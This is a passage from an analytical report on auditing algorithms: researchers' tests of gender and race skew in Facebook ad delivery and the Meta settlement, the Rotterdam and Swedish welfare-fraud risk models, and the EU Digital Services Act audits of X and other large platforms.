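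Kentucky's own case is still at an early stage. The Scott Circuit Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2026) allowed it to proceed in February, but the judge had to assume the allegations were true and did not decide whether the state had proved them. The order mentions the October 2024 seal but mentions no decision to lift it.

A judge in New York has demanded more of the context that the Kentucky complaint lacks. The state's lawyers had subpoenaed a board member of ByteDance Ltd., TikTok's Chinese parent company, and obtained two board presentations on the platform's growth, safety and user experience. ByteDance had not searched for board records and argued that a search would be futile.

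In *People v TikTok Inc* (2026), the New York Supreme Court ordered the defendant companies in March to produce board presentations, minutes and reports going back to 2017. If records do not exist, someone with first-hand knowledge must swear to that and describe the search. The companies must also explain under oath how they calculated their financial figures and what data they left out. They had 30 days to give this material to the state, but the order does not require them to publish it.

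## Facebook's delivery of adverts: a bias found by outside tests

Researchers discovered that Facebook delivered job and housing adverts unevenly by gender and race. They bought adverts, as any customer can, and studied Facebook's own reports on who had seen them. They did not need leaks or lawsuits, which provided most of what the public knows about Google's ranking signals and TikTok's feed. This kind of bias is the strongest argument for black-box tests, because a machine-learning model can learn to show lumber jobs to men without anyone at the company deciding that it should, so there may be no written rule for an insider to leak.

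### How an advert finds its audience

An advertiser writes the advert, sets a budget and chooses a target audience, such as all adults in North Carolina. Facebook then decides which of those people see it. Whenever there is space for an advert on someone's screen, the adverts aimed at that person compete in an automated auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for each advert's score:

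total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the model's prediction of how likely this person is to click or do whatever else the advertiser wants. Meta usually chooses the bid too, within the advertiser's budget.

Suppose a logging company bids $10 per click on a job advert, and the model predicts a 2% chance that one man will click and a 1% chance that one woman will. Before any adjustment for quality, the advert is worth 20 cents in his auction and 10 cents in hers. If a rival advert is worth 15 cents in both, he sees the logging advert and she doesn't, even though the company wanted to reach them equally.

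### Same audience, budget and time

A lumber advert may reach mostly men for reasons unrelated to the model. The advertiser may have targeted men, more men may have been online that day, or other companies may have bid more for women. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, ruled out these explanations by running adverts at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and varying only the content and the linked page.

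Facebook told advertisers the gender and location of the people reached, but not their race. The team therefore used North Carolina's public voter records, which include race, to build an audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. They could then infer people's race from the locations Facebook reported. About 10% of deliveries fell outside the chosen areas, so the team could not classify them.

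The researchers advertised 11 kinds of job, each with five different pictures. Facebook showed the adverts for lumber jobs to an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and the audience for taxi jobs was 75% Black.

The racial make-up of the audience also varied between housing adverts. Black users made up over 72% of the audience for luxury rentals but only 51% for cheap houses for sale, so Facebook was not simply steering expensive homes towards white users. The team tested only its own adverts and could not say how often the delivery of real employers' and landlords' adverts was skewed in the same way.

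### How much a gap can prove

Suppose Facebook shows two job adverts to 10,000 people each. Women make up 55% of the first audience and 45% of the second. The researchers' test compares this gap with the differences that luck alone would typically produce, known as the standard error. Women make up half of the two audiences combined, so:

standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/10,000 + 1/10,000)) ≈ 0.00707

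Z = (0.55 − 0.45) ÷ 0.00707 ≈ 14.1

A Z above 1.96 is conventionally considered statistically significant, meaning that luck would produce a gap this large less than 5% of the time. A Z of 14 practically rules out luck, provided the two audiences are independent samples. With only 100 people per advert, the same ten-point gap would give a Z of 1.4, which could easily be luck. A larger Z makes the researchers more certain that a gap exists, but it does not mean the gap is large or harmful.

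If the adverts also had the same target audience, budget and timing, the difference came from how the platform delivered them. But the Z statistic of 14 does not show whether the model reacted to the picture, the employer's name or the clicks of earlier viewers.

### Pictures that nobody could see

To narrow down the cause, Ali and colleagues took photographs that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98% transparent. Users saw a blank white square, but the image file still contained the picture. When the team targeted all US adults, the audience for the invisible "masculine" pictures was about 60% male, compared with about 45% for the "feminine" ones.

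People couldn't see the pictures, and so could not have reacted to them, which means Facebook's software had almost certainly analysed the images and predicted who would be interested. In another test, the team swapped the pictures on two running adverts, one for bodybuilding and one for cosmetics. The gender balance of their audiences reversed within an hour, although men and women had not significantly changed how often they clicked.

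An advert's budget also affected who saw it. The team ran one advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50, and the male share of its audience fell from over 55% at the lowest budgets to under 45% at the highest. This fits an earlier theory that women cost more to reach, so advertisers with small budgets lose more of the auctions for them.

### Equally qualified for the job

Facebook could still have argued that its model was matching people with jobs they were qualified for, which US law may allow. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested this by pairing real vacancies that had similar requirements but came from employers or industries with different shares of women.

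| Job | More male workforce | More female workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (over half are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% women in car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% women in jewellery shops) |

The researchers ran each pair of adverts three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn. On Facebook, the gender gap was statistically significant in all nine runs. The Domino's advert, for example, reached a larger share of men than the Instacart one. On LinkedIn, the gap was significant in only one of the nine runs, and barely so.

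The LinkedIn result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some samples were small. In one set of runs, LinkedIn also hid the location of 31% to 43% of views, which the researchers needed to infer gender. In one run, women accounted for 52% of the classifiable views of the car dealer's advert and 46% of those of the jeweller's. This six-point gap was not statistically significant, as there were only about 660 such views in total.

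For these adverts, the researchers had asked the platforms to find people likely to apply, so Facebook could have blamed the gaps on the advertiser's choice of goal. When the researchers instead asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible, the gaps shrank but remained significant in at least two of three runs for each job.

The study could not rule out that men and women differ in how much these employers interest them, in which case accurate predictions of who will click could produce the same gap. That might explain Facebook's behaviour without making it lawful, since interest in an employer is not a job qualification.

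### Adverts for colleges

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, used the same approach to study race. They paired for-profit colleges with public ones that also offered online degrees and admitted most applicants (nearly half in one case). Black students make up 25% of enrolment at US for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones.

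In all six tests using plain adverts that showed a logo or campus, Facebook delivered the for-profit college's advert to a larger share of Black users, and five of the gaps were significant. Using pictures of students from the colleges' own adverts widened the gaps, in one comparison from seven percentage points to 11.

In this case, the people who saw an advert more often may have been worse off. The researchers cite studies linking for-profit colleges to lower earnings and more loan defaults than at comparable institutions. They also tested adverts for colleges that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. Black users made up 52% of the audience for DeVry University's advert and 44% for Colorado State's.

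### From the tests to a settlement

Early criticism of Facebook's adverts concerned targeting. ProPublica revealed in 2016 that housing advertisers could exclude African Americans. In a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, Facebook agreed to stop housing, job and credit advertisers from targeting people by age, gender or ZIP code. Ali and colleagues showed that delivery could be skewed even when the advertiser targeted everyone, so restricting targeting would not be enough to prevent bias.

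The US housing department accused Facebook of housing discrimination a few days before that study came out. Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that the company's delivery systems discriminated. In an earlier case, it had argued that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". The paired adverts are strong evidence against that earlier argument.

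The Justice Department took over the housing case, then sued and announced a settlement on the same day in June 2022. According to Claims Journal (2022), the department said Facebook's 2019 changes had not dealt with the use of machine learning to deliver adverts. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty, and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System. In a January 2023 statement reposted by TipRanks, Meta's civil rights chief, Roy Austin Jr, said the system was running for US housing adverts and would be extended to adverts for jobs and credit, an extension the settlement did not require.

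The system compares the people who see a housing advert with its "eligible audience", the users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen any advert on Meta in the past 30 days. It counts impressions, meaning each time someone sees an advert. If women receive half of the eligible audience's impressions but 60% of this advert's, the variance is:

½ × (|0.5 − 0.6| + |0.5 − 0.4|) = 0.10, or 10%

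The system then raises or lowers the advert's bids for different users to reduce the variance. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes.

The agreed targets required variance by gender to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of housing adverts with at least 1,000 impressions, and variance by race to be within the same limit for 81% of them. A 5% limit applied to smaller shares of adverts. The two adverts in the earlier example, whose audiences were 55% and 45% women, would both meet even the 5% limit if women made up half of the eligible audience and each person saw the advert once. The settlement therefore allowed gaps that a significance test would detect with near certainty.

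### The reviewer's limited view

An outside firm, Guidehouse, checked whether Meta met the targets. Meta proposed the firm, subject to the Justice Department's consent, and paid it, so this was close to a commissioned audit. Every four months, Meta gave Guidehouse totals for each advert, and Guidehouse recalculated the variance and compared it with the targets.

According to Imana and colleagues, Guidehouse had no access to Meta's internal data, ran no test adverts and received no information about costs. It could catch mistakes in Meta's arithmetic but had little means of checking whether Meta had counted viewers correctly. The Justice Department's case page for *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, last updated in January 2025, lists five of Guidehouse's reports.

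### Testing the remedy

Imana, Shen and colleagues ran their own check by placing the same advert twice, with one copy labelled as housing to turn the system on. Meta requires real housing adverts to carry the label, so they advertised other products. In all 18 tests of race, the estimated variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it.

This is good evidence that the system changed delivery, but weaker evidence that it reached the right target. The researchers could not see the eligible audience, so they estimated it from the average result of the adverts with the system on. Those adverts were bound to look closer to the estimate because it was their own average.

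With the correction system on, adverts reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02%. In four of six tests of a hair-product advert, both groups being compared saw the advert less. The two copies of each advert ran on separate audiences to avoid bidding against each other, so differences in competition may account for some of these differences.

The system seemed to have less effect on job and credit adverts, to which Facebook had extended it voluntarily, than on housing adverts. Black users made up 43% to 44% of the hair-product advert's audience when the researchers labelled it as a housing advert, but 55% to 60% when they labelled it as a job or credit advert. Without the system, the share was 60% to 65%. The researchers used only one product for this comparison, but the difference appeared with all three audiences they tried.

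They also criticised the settlement's terms. Because the targets count impressions, showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. The targets also give every advert equal weight, however many people see it. Using a sample of political adverts, the researchers calculated that Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving out the largest adverts, which accounted for 79% of all impressions, though they did not show that Meta had done this.

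A simpler method worked better in their tests. They split a $20 budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and ran a separate campaign for each group. In the vast majority of tests, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. However, few advertisers know the race of their audience, so Meta would probably have to split the budget itself.

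The settlement's extended term ended on 27 June 2026, the date both sides had given the judge in a letter published by Docket Alarm. Neither side seems to have announced a further extension or said whether Meta still uses the system.

### Audits with the platform's help

None of these audits cites a leaked or released Facebook document that describes the skew. The housing department investigated before bringing its charge and may have seen records it did not publish. Such records could show whether and when staff knew about the problem, which tests using paired adverts cannot show.

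Testing through the advertising system is also slow and expensive. The 2021 comparison of Facebook and LinkedIn took months to design and cost nearly $5,000. In *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann propose that platforms let approved researchers query the relevance model directly.

An auditor would recruit volunteers who had given their gender, race or qualifications, then upload an advert and a separate list of people for each group. The platform would use its model to score how relevant the advert was to each person. It would return only the distribution of scores for each group, with random noise added so that the results would look nearly the same whether or not any one volunteer had taken part. This guarantee is called differential privacy. The auditor could then compare the groups without seeing anyone's score or the platform's code.

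Noise makes small differences harder to detect, so the auditor needs more volunteers. For the measure of fairness the researchers analysed, an audit with noise needs about four times as many volunteers as one without it in typical conditions, and never more than 6.34 times as many.

The proposal works only if the platform runs the same model that it uses for real adverts and reports the scores honestly. It would also miss any skew that arises in the auction. A small employer's adverts could get the same relevance scores for women as for men, and women could still see fewer of them because other companies had outbid the employer.

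## Welfare-fraud scores in Rotterdam and Sweden: what access to the model or its results showed

Rotterdam gave reporters a working copy of the model it had used to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud, which is more than those researchers want from Facebook. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency would not say how many people its model had flagged, but reporters obtained some of the model's results through another public body. Those results showed how often the people flagged had done nothing wrong, which the Rotterdam file could not show.

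### Five hundred decision trees

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients using a machine-learning model it had built with the consultancy Accenture. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, reports that the model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' personal assessments and comments on people's appearance.

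The model consists of decision trees. Each tree is a series of up to nine questions, such as whether the person is a woman, and the answers lead to a number. A single tree predicts poorly, so the software builds a second to correct the first one's mistakes, then a third, and so on up to 500. It adds up the numbers from all the trees and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Models of this type usually use this formula:

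score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

A total of 0.2 gives a score of 0.55. If weaker Dutch changed the numbers from a few dozen trees enough to raise the total to 0.4, the score would be 0.60. An official could read every tree without finding a rule about investigating people with poor Dutch.

The model learned from people the city had already investigated, some chosen at random and others because of anonymous tips or campaigns aimed at particular groups. Only 52 of these people were under 27, although a representative set would have included about 880. Age was still by far the most important input.

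Each year the city typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 people with the highest scores. Some only had to send documents such as bank statements. Others had home visits, in which investigators reportedly searched through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors cost some people part or all of their benefits.

### The Court of Audit's warning

In 2021, the city's Court of Audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, reviewed the model. Its report, *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and bias the results, and that the city had not done enough to prevent this. The auditors could not trace how officials had settled ethical questions. They also found that people called in for a check could not properly see what part the algorithm had played. The city's executive accepted all six recommendations. According to Gemeente.nu, a Dutch site about local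 government, a follow-up review was much milder.

Rotterdam assured the national government that its developers looked critically at whether inputs were useful and non-discriminatory, according to a minister's answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The model's code included a script to check whether it selected too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status, but the city later confirmed that it had not used the script. Both statements could be true, since developers can examine every input without measuring whom the finished model selects.

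### What the city handed over

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, seeking the code, trained model and training data behind systems like Rotterdam's. Rotterdam first released the code used to build the model, a list of inputs ranked by importance, performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. In autumn 2022, after months of negotiation, it agreed to release the trained model. None of the dozens of other cities the reporters contacted released as much.

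Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each input instead. The file with the charts also held the underlying rows of data about real people, without their names or postcodes. The city said this "should not have happened" and asked the reporters to delete the data. They kept it for their analysis and decided to delete it after publication. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, notes that most municipalities are less forthcoming.

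The investigation, published with WIRED in March 2023, therefore relied on a compelled disclosure and an accidental leak. The charts alone would have shown how common each characteristic was, but not how the characteristics combined in real people.

### Changing one characteristic at a time

Braun and colleagues compared groups in two ways. They first scored the people in the data as they were and compared, for example, men with women. Then they made two copies of the data, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and scored both. Because the copies differed only in gender, any difference in scores had to come from gender. They counted a score as high-risk if it would have been in the top 10% of scores in the original data, the same cut-off as in the city's unused script.

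The second method separates an input's own effect from the effects of characteristics correlated with it. In the original data, parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of 1.7. When the reporters set everyone's number of children to one and left unrelated inputs unchanged, the factor was only 1.09, so most of the gap came from other characteristics of parents.

Women's average risk score was 0.01 higher than men's in the original data, but almost 0.02 higher when only gender was changed. That small difference made women 1.25 times as likely to be classed as high-risk, because many people had scores near the cut-off. Language had a stronger effect. Recording everyone's Dutch as poor instead of good made people about 2.2 times as likely to get that label. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selection by language to be indirect discrimination by origin.

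The reporters also changed several characteristics at once to create profiles based partly on people they had interviewed.

| Profile given to everyone in the data | Share classed as high-risk |
|---|---|
| None (original data) | 10% |
| Migrant worker: Arabic-speaking man with weak Dutch, sharing a home in a largely migrant district | Over 16% |
| Migrant mother: the migrant profile combined with that of a mother short of money | Over 26% |
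| Mother aged 28 with two children and money problems | Over 28% |

The migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be rated high-risk as a single Dutch man with the opposite characteristics. These results are exact for this model and data, but less exact for the city as a whole. The training data contained too many people who had broken the rules, so the model's scores ran high. With an estimate of the real, lower cut-off, nearly half the migrant mothers would have been rated high-risk. Some of the altered profiles were also unlikely, such as someone over 60 with a small child. The file was the 2020–21 version of a model that the city retrained every year.

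Rotterdam did not release the outcomes of past investigations, so the reporters could not tell whether high-scoring groups broke the rules more often. If those groups did, a fraud model would be expected to score them higher.

The city's own evaluation found the model 50% better than choosing people at random. About 21% of randomly chosen recipients had broken some rule. If "50% better" means half as many cases again, 1,000 investigations would find:

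Random choice: 1,000 × 0.21 = 210 cases
Model: 210 × 1.5 = 315 cases

The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell looked at one of the model's performance curves and called it "essentially random guessing". That seems slightly harsh if the model found 105 extra cases, but 685 of the 1,000 people would still have been investigated without a case being found. A "case" could also be someone failing to report a change in income or living arrangements without intending to cheat.

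### Why Rotterdam stopped

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had changed the selection of inputs four times, and it suspended the model in 2021 because it could not remove the bias. It also concluded that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background, though it pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands have low literacy too.

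WIRED's story about a woman the model had ranked as high-risk, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, instead links the suspension to the outside auditors' criticism. The two explanations are compatible. Members of parliament were asking about the reported bias by April 2021, and the city suspended the model in the middle of that year. The reporters' stories could not have caused the suspension, since they were published well over a year after it.

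### Sweden's refusals

Försäkringskassan, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, pays parents who miss work to look after a sick child. It used machine learning to pick out applications to check for mistakes or fraud. Lighthouse Reports first asked the agency about its risk-scoring systems in October 2021 and was refused for three years. The agency would not disclose the code, the inputs or whether it had trained its models on random samples, saying that disclosure could help fraudsters. When the reporters then asked for figures that the agency had already printed in its annual reports, it said those were confidential too.

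The data came from the ISF, the inspectorate that supervises the agency. In a 2018 report, the ISF concluded that the model did not treat people equally. The agency rejected this conclusion and questioned whether the inspectorate's tests were "accepted ways of testing equal treatment". The ISF released the data behind the report when the reporters requested it, although the agency had refused to release the same dataset.

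### Who was wrongly flagged

The dataset covers 6,129 people whose applications the agency checked in 2017, and records whether the agency found a mistake. The model selected 5,082 of them, and the agency chose the other 1,047 at random. The random group is valuable because it gives an estimate of how often each kind of applicant makes mistakes, unaffected by the model's selection.

Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet applied six definitions of fairness. The three easiest to compare are how likely a group's members were to be selected, how likely they were to be selected if they had made no mistake, and precision, the share of a group's flags that uncovered a mistake. A ratio of 1 between two groups would mean equal treatment on that measure.

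| Comparison | Selection | Selection despite no mistake | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women to men | Over 1.5 | Over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign to Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree to degree | 3.3 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below to above median income | 3.0 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

The evidence is clearest for women. In the random group, women made no more mistakes than men, but the model selected them more often and was right about them slightly less often. The absolute risk of being selected was small, at roughly six in every 1,000 women and four in every 1,000 men if the model scored all 977,730 applicants that year, as the reporters assumed.

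In the other three rows, the model was more often right about the people it flagged in these groups, but it also flagged more of their blameless members. An invented example shows how both can happen. Two groups each have 1,000 people, of whom 200 have made a mistake. The model flags 100 people in the first group and is right about 30, and it flags 40 in the second and is right about 10.

Precision: 30 ÷ 100 = 30%, against 10 ÷ 40 = 25%
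Wrongly flagged: 70 ÷ 800 = 8.75%, against 30 ÷ 800 = 3.75%

An agency that looks only at precision could conclude that its model favours the first group, even though innocent people in that group are more than twice as likely to face an investigation.

Amnesty International (2024) reviewed the analysis and called for the agency to stop using the system immediately. Amnesty was campaigning on the subject, but academics also reviewed the work, and the reporters published the data, so anyone can repeat the calculations.

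### The agency's own test

The reporters obtained a document describing how the agency checks its models for equal treatment. The first step compares a group's share of the people the model flags with its share of a random sample. The group fails if the first share is double or half the second, or if the two differ by more than 30 percentage points. If it passes, the check ends. If it fails, the agency compares the group's share of flags with its share of correct flags, and allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points. Lawyers review any group that fails both steps.

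The 2017 data would have passed. Only the group with degrees failed the first step, because its share had halved, and it passed the second. Men made up 43.94% of the random sample, so their share of the people selected could fall to just above 21.97% without failing the first step. The model could therefore select about 3.5 women for every man without the agency having to ask why.

The agency did not dispute the reporters' findings. It said that its models were more accurate than random selection, and argued that wrongly selecting some groups more often does not disadvantage them, because a person always makes the final decision. The second argument is weak, since an investigation can be a burden even if it finds nothing wrong. The agency reported to the government that it makes some checks on this benefit before paying (Försäkringskassan, 2025), so a wrong flag could delay a parent's payment.

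The agency also justified its secrecy by the scale of fraud, estimating that parents deliberately cheated it of 800 million kronor a year through this benefit. It had counted any application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud, without establishing intent, and would not explain why it chose two. With a threshold of four days, the share of faulty applications that counted as fraud fell from nearly a quarter to just over 6%.

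### A regulator's unfinished inquiry

In June 2025 Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry with a letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025). In it, IMY cites the Lighthouse Reports article and asks the agency which personal data it used, how any algorithm worked and whether anyone had assessed the risks. The agency was legally required to answer.

It replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the machine-learning profile just over a month earlier, about six weeks after IMY's letter. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case in November because the processing had ended. The two-page decision does not describe the profile's inputs or rule on whether the profile was legal.

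The agency told Computer Weekly (*Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*) that it had stopped using the profile to check whether the profile complied with the EU's new AI law. It had no plans to bring the profile back, since employers now send it data on absences. The timing suggests that the inquiry also influenced the decision, but the agency did not say so.

Försäkringskassan still uses risk profiling. Its March report to the government, *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026), describes one profile in operation for sickness benefit and a pilot aimed at the 8% who account for 80% of deliberate wrongful payments. The agency says it assesses the risk of discrimination before using such AI, but the report gives no results by group. In July the government appointed an inquiry into how agencies may use personal data to prevent wrongful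 payments, according to Regeringskansliet's *Utredning ska se över myndigheters möjligheter att motverka felaktiga utbetalningar* (2026). Lund (2026), in *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI*, reported in November that IMY was reviewing how another agency, the public employment service, uses AI to assess jobseekers.

### Causes in one city, outcomes in the other country

With the Rotterdam model, reporters could prove that being a woman raised a person's score, and by how much, but not that the increase was unjustified. The Swedish data showed that the model selected women more often although they made no more mistakes than men, but not whether it used gender directly or relied on a proxy. If it relied on a proxy, removing gender from the inputs would do little. The Swedish data also listed each characteristic separately, so nobody could check how the model treated women with a foreign background,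 whereas the Rotterdam reporters could combine characteristics freely.

Rotterdam and the Swedish agency each had a model and its outcomes. An auditor with access to the two could answer both questions, and researchers are studying how to provide such access safely.

### Why one request worked

The strength of freedom-of-information law does not explain the difference in openness. Sweden has one of the world's oldest such laws and regularly tops transparency rankings, yet Lighthouse Reports found its agency by far the least open in nine countries. Rotterdam's openness was not typical of Dutch cities either. Its director of income, Annemarie de Rotte, said the city wanted to be transparent and to learn from outsiders.

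Rotterdam also risked less by disclosing its model. Its auditors had already criticised the model publicly, and the city had stopped using it, so fraudsters could gain little from studying it. The Swedish model was still in use when the agency refused to release information about it. That is a fair reason to withhold the inputs, but a poor reason to withhold the 2017 results broken down by gender or country of birth, because applicants can't change either to avoid a check. The ISF's decision to release the 2017 data shows that Swedish law allowed it.

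In both cases, reporters needed data that the organisation under investigation had not meant to give them. In Sweden, a second public body held a copy, and in Rotterdam, officials did not notice that the file of charts also contained the training data. Rotterdam was open to a point, but it declined to share details of the replacement model it was developing.

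## Audits required by EU law: X and the other large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to hire an independent auditor every year, give that auditor access to their data, systems, staff and premises, and publish the report. They can't turn auditors away as Sweden's Social Insurance Agency turned away reporters for three years. In the first two rounds, the reports disclosed a few of the thresholds that platforms use in moderation and almost nothing about how they rank posts. The European Commission, which enforces the law, later fined X for breaching three duties, two of which X's auditor had found it met.

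### What the law requires

The audit rules cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, so these are commissioned audits, but the auditor has a legal right to inside access. Zornetta (2026) sets out the safeguards in *Beyond Self-Reporting*. Auditors must not have provided other services to the platform in the previous 12 months, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result.

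For each duty, the auditor must conclude "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The platform then has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations. It can decline them if it gives reasons and proposes another way to comply.

Platforms must explain in their terms and conditions the "main parameters" of their recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees. The explanation must include which criteria matter most and why. Platforms must also let users switch between the available versions, at least one of which must not rely on profiling.

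The law does not define "main parameters" any further. According to Chapman's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (2025), TikTok took the term to mean "broad categories of signals", Snapchat's owner chose "primary factors determining output", and YouTube and X left it undefined. The EU's detailed audit rules supply no benchmarks either, so auditors have mostly used the platforms' own. Claire Pershan of the Mozilla Foundation, quoted by Zornetta, complained that companies can provide the "answer key against which auditors will grade their homework".

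### One duty, five different checks

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok handled the same duties in the first round of audits, including the duty to let users change their recommender settings. X's two audits, FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) and BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), add two more approaches.

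| Service and auditor | How the auditor checked the settings |
|---|---|
| YouTube (EY, 2024) | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings |
| Facebook and Instagram (EY, 2024) | Confirmed that the control existed and was easy to reach |
| TikTok (KPMG, 2024) | Could not establish that the control worked properly throughout the period |
| X (FTI Consulting, 2024) | Planned fuller tests but lacked the resources, according to Chapman |
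| X (BDO, 2025) | Questioned staff, read public documents and looked at the "For You" and "Following" tabs |

Only the YouTube check gives much reason to believe that the control has any effect, and EY did not report how much YouTube's recommendations changed. A button with no effect could have passed the Facebook check. EY audited both services, so the choice of firm does not explain the difference between the checks.

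Solarova and colleagues think that an auditor's honesty about the limits of a test counted against the platform. They describe TikTok's results as negative where its auditor admitted such limits. Zornetta, however, counts 11 partial failures for TikTok and no outright ones.

The checks on advertising varied just as much. EU law bans platforms from targeting adverts by profiling people on sensitive data such as health, politics or sexual orientation. EY looked at the list of targeting options at YouTube, and noted at Meta that advertisers were contractually responsible for the data they used. KPMG tested whether TikTok blocked forbidden keywords, and BDO looked through X's targeting menu. None of these checks could have detected the kind of racial skew that researchers found in the delivery of Facebook's job adverts.

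Platforms also may not profile users for advertising if they know "with reasonable certainty" that those users are minors. EY accepted Meta's definition of reasonable certainty, which was the age the user had given. EY also reported that YouTube's system sorted adults from minors "with reasonable accuracy" but published no accuracy figure.

Solarova and colleagues want auditors to use sock puppet accounts and observe what the platform shows those accounts, partly because a platform's own explanations can be wrong. They cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

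### What most auditors left out

EY gave no opinion on 14 of Facebook's duties because the Commission was investigating them and might have evidence that EY had not seen. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds no legal basis for withholding an opinion on these grounds and points out that duties under investigation are the ones that most need an audit.

EY's contract with Meta also ruled out giving opinions on what the law means. In its YouTube report, EY declined to offer any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found similar statements from KPMG and Deloitte. EY had inspected the documentation for YouTube's recommender system and its code, which few outsiders ever see, but reported only that the main parameters matched YouTube's public explanation.

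### X's first auditor

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 first-round audits. X hired FTI Consulting, which gave opinions even on duties under investigation. Albert notes in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that FTI was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on how a platform assesses and reduces risks to society, such as the spread of illegal content.

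FTI Consulting found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems contribute to these risks. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves some borderline posts up but limits how far they spread. X counted the policy only as a way to reduce risk, although leaving the posts up could also create risk. X told the auditors that it had assessed the risks from its use of data, but did not provide the assessment.

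The auditors concluded that X's terms did not adequately explain the main parameters of its recommender systems, and that X relied on users to give their true age. They could not gather enough evidence to judge whether X handled reports of illegal content promptly and objectively. The audit's summary table is also inconsistent, listing the duty to confirm receipt of these reports once as met and once as breached.

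X fixed some small problems quickly. According to X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), it had repaired confusing links to its contact forms by August 2024. But Albert reports that X rejected the recommendations on risk, citing the Commission's investigation and the chance that the Commission would interpret the law differently.

### A new auditor

For the second round of audits, X replaced FTI Consulting with the accounting firm BDO. Of the 19 services, only AliExpress also changed auditors. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group advises that auditors should often withhold an opinion on duties the Commission is investigating.

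BDO followed this advice. Of the 75 requirements in its audit, it gave no opinion on ten that were under investigation. Another 14 had not come up in practice, so BDO reviewed only X's procedures for them. X passed the other 51, some with comments. The overall opinion was "negative" in both years, but FTI Consulting had found breaches, whereas BDO stated that its opinion would have been "positive with comments" without the ten under investigation.

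BDO also passed X on two duties that X had failed the year before. The first was to explain the main parameters. BDO questioned staff, reviewed X's documentation and concluded that it covered the most significant criteria and why they mattered. X may have improved its explanation in the meantime, but BDO's published entry describes no change. The second was to protect minors. BDO found that X automatically removes users under 13, but did not explain in its entry how X would recognise a child who gave a false age.

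The independence rules don't stop a platform from dropping an auditor whose conclusions it dislikes. The sequence of events doesn't prove that X did this, and some other EU rules require companies to change auditors from time to time. But the effect was that, in the second year, no auditor gave an opinion on the duties over which X and the Commission were in dispute. This was predictable, because the industry group's advice was already public.

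### The Commission's findings on X

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023 and sent it preliminary findings on three duties in July 2024, about six weeks before FTI Consulting finished its report. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaching all three. In January 2026 the US House Judiciary Committee posted the full text of the European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025), which the Commission had marked as sensitive.

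| Duty | FTI Consulting, 2024 | BDO, 2025 | Commission, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not designing the service to deceive users | Negative | No opinion | Breach |
| Public library of adverts | Positive with comments | No opinion | Breach |
| Researchers' access to public data | Positive | No opinion | Breach |
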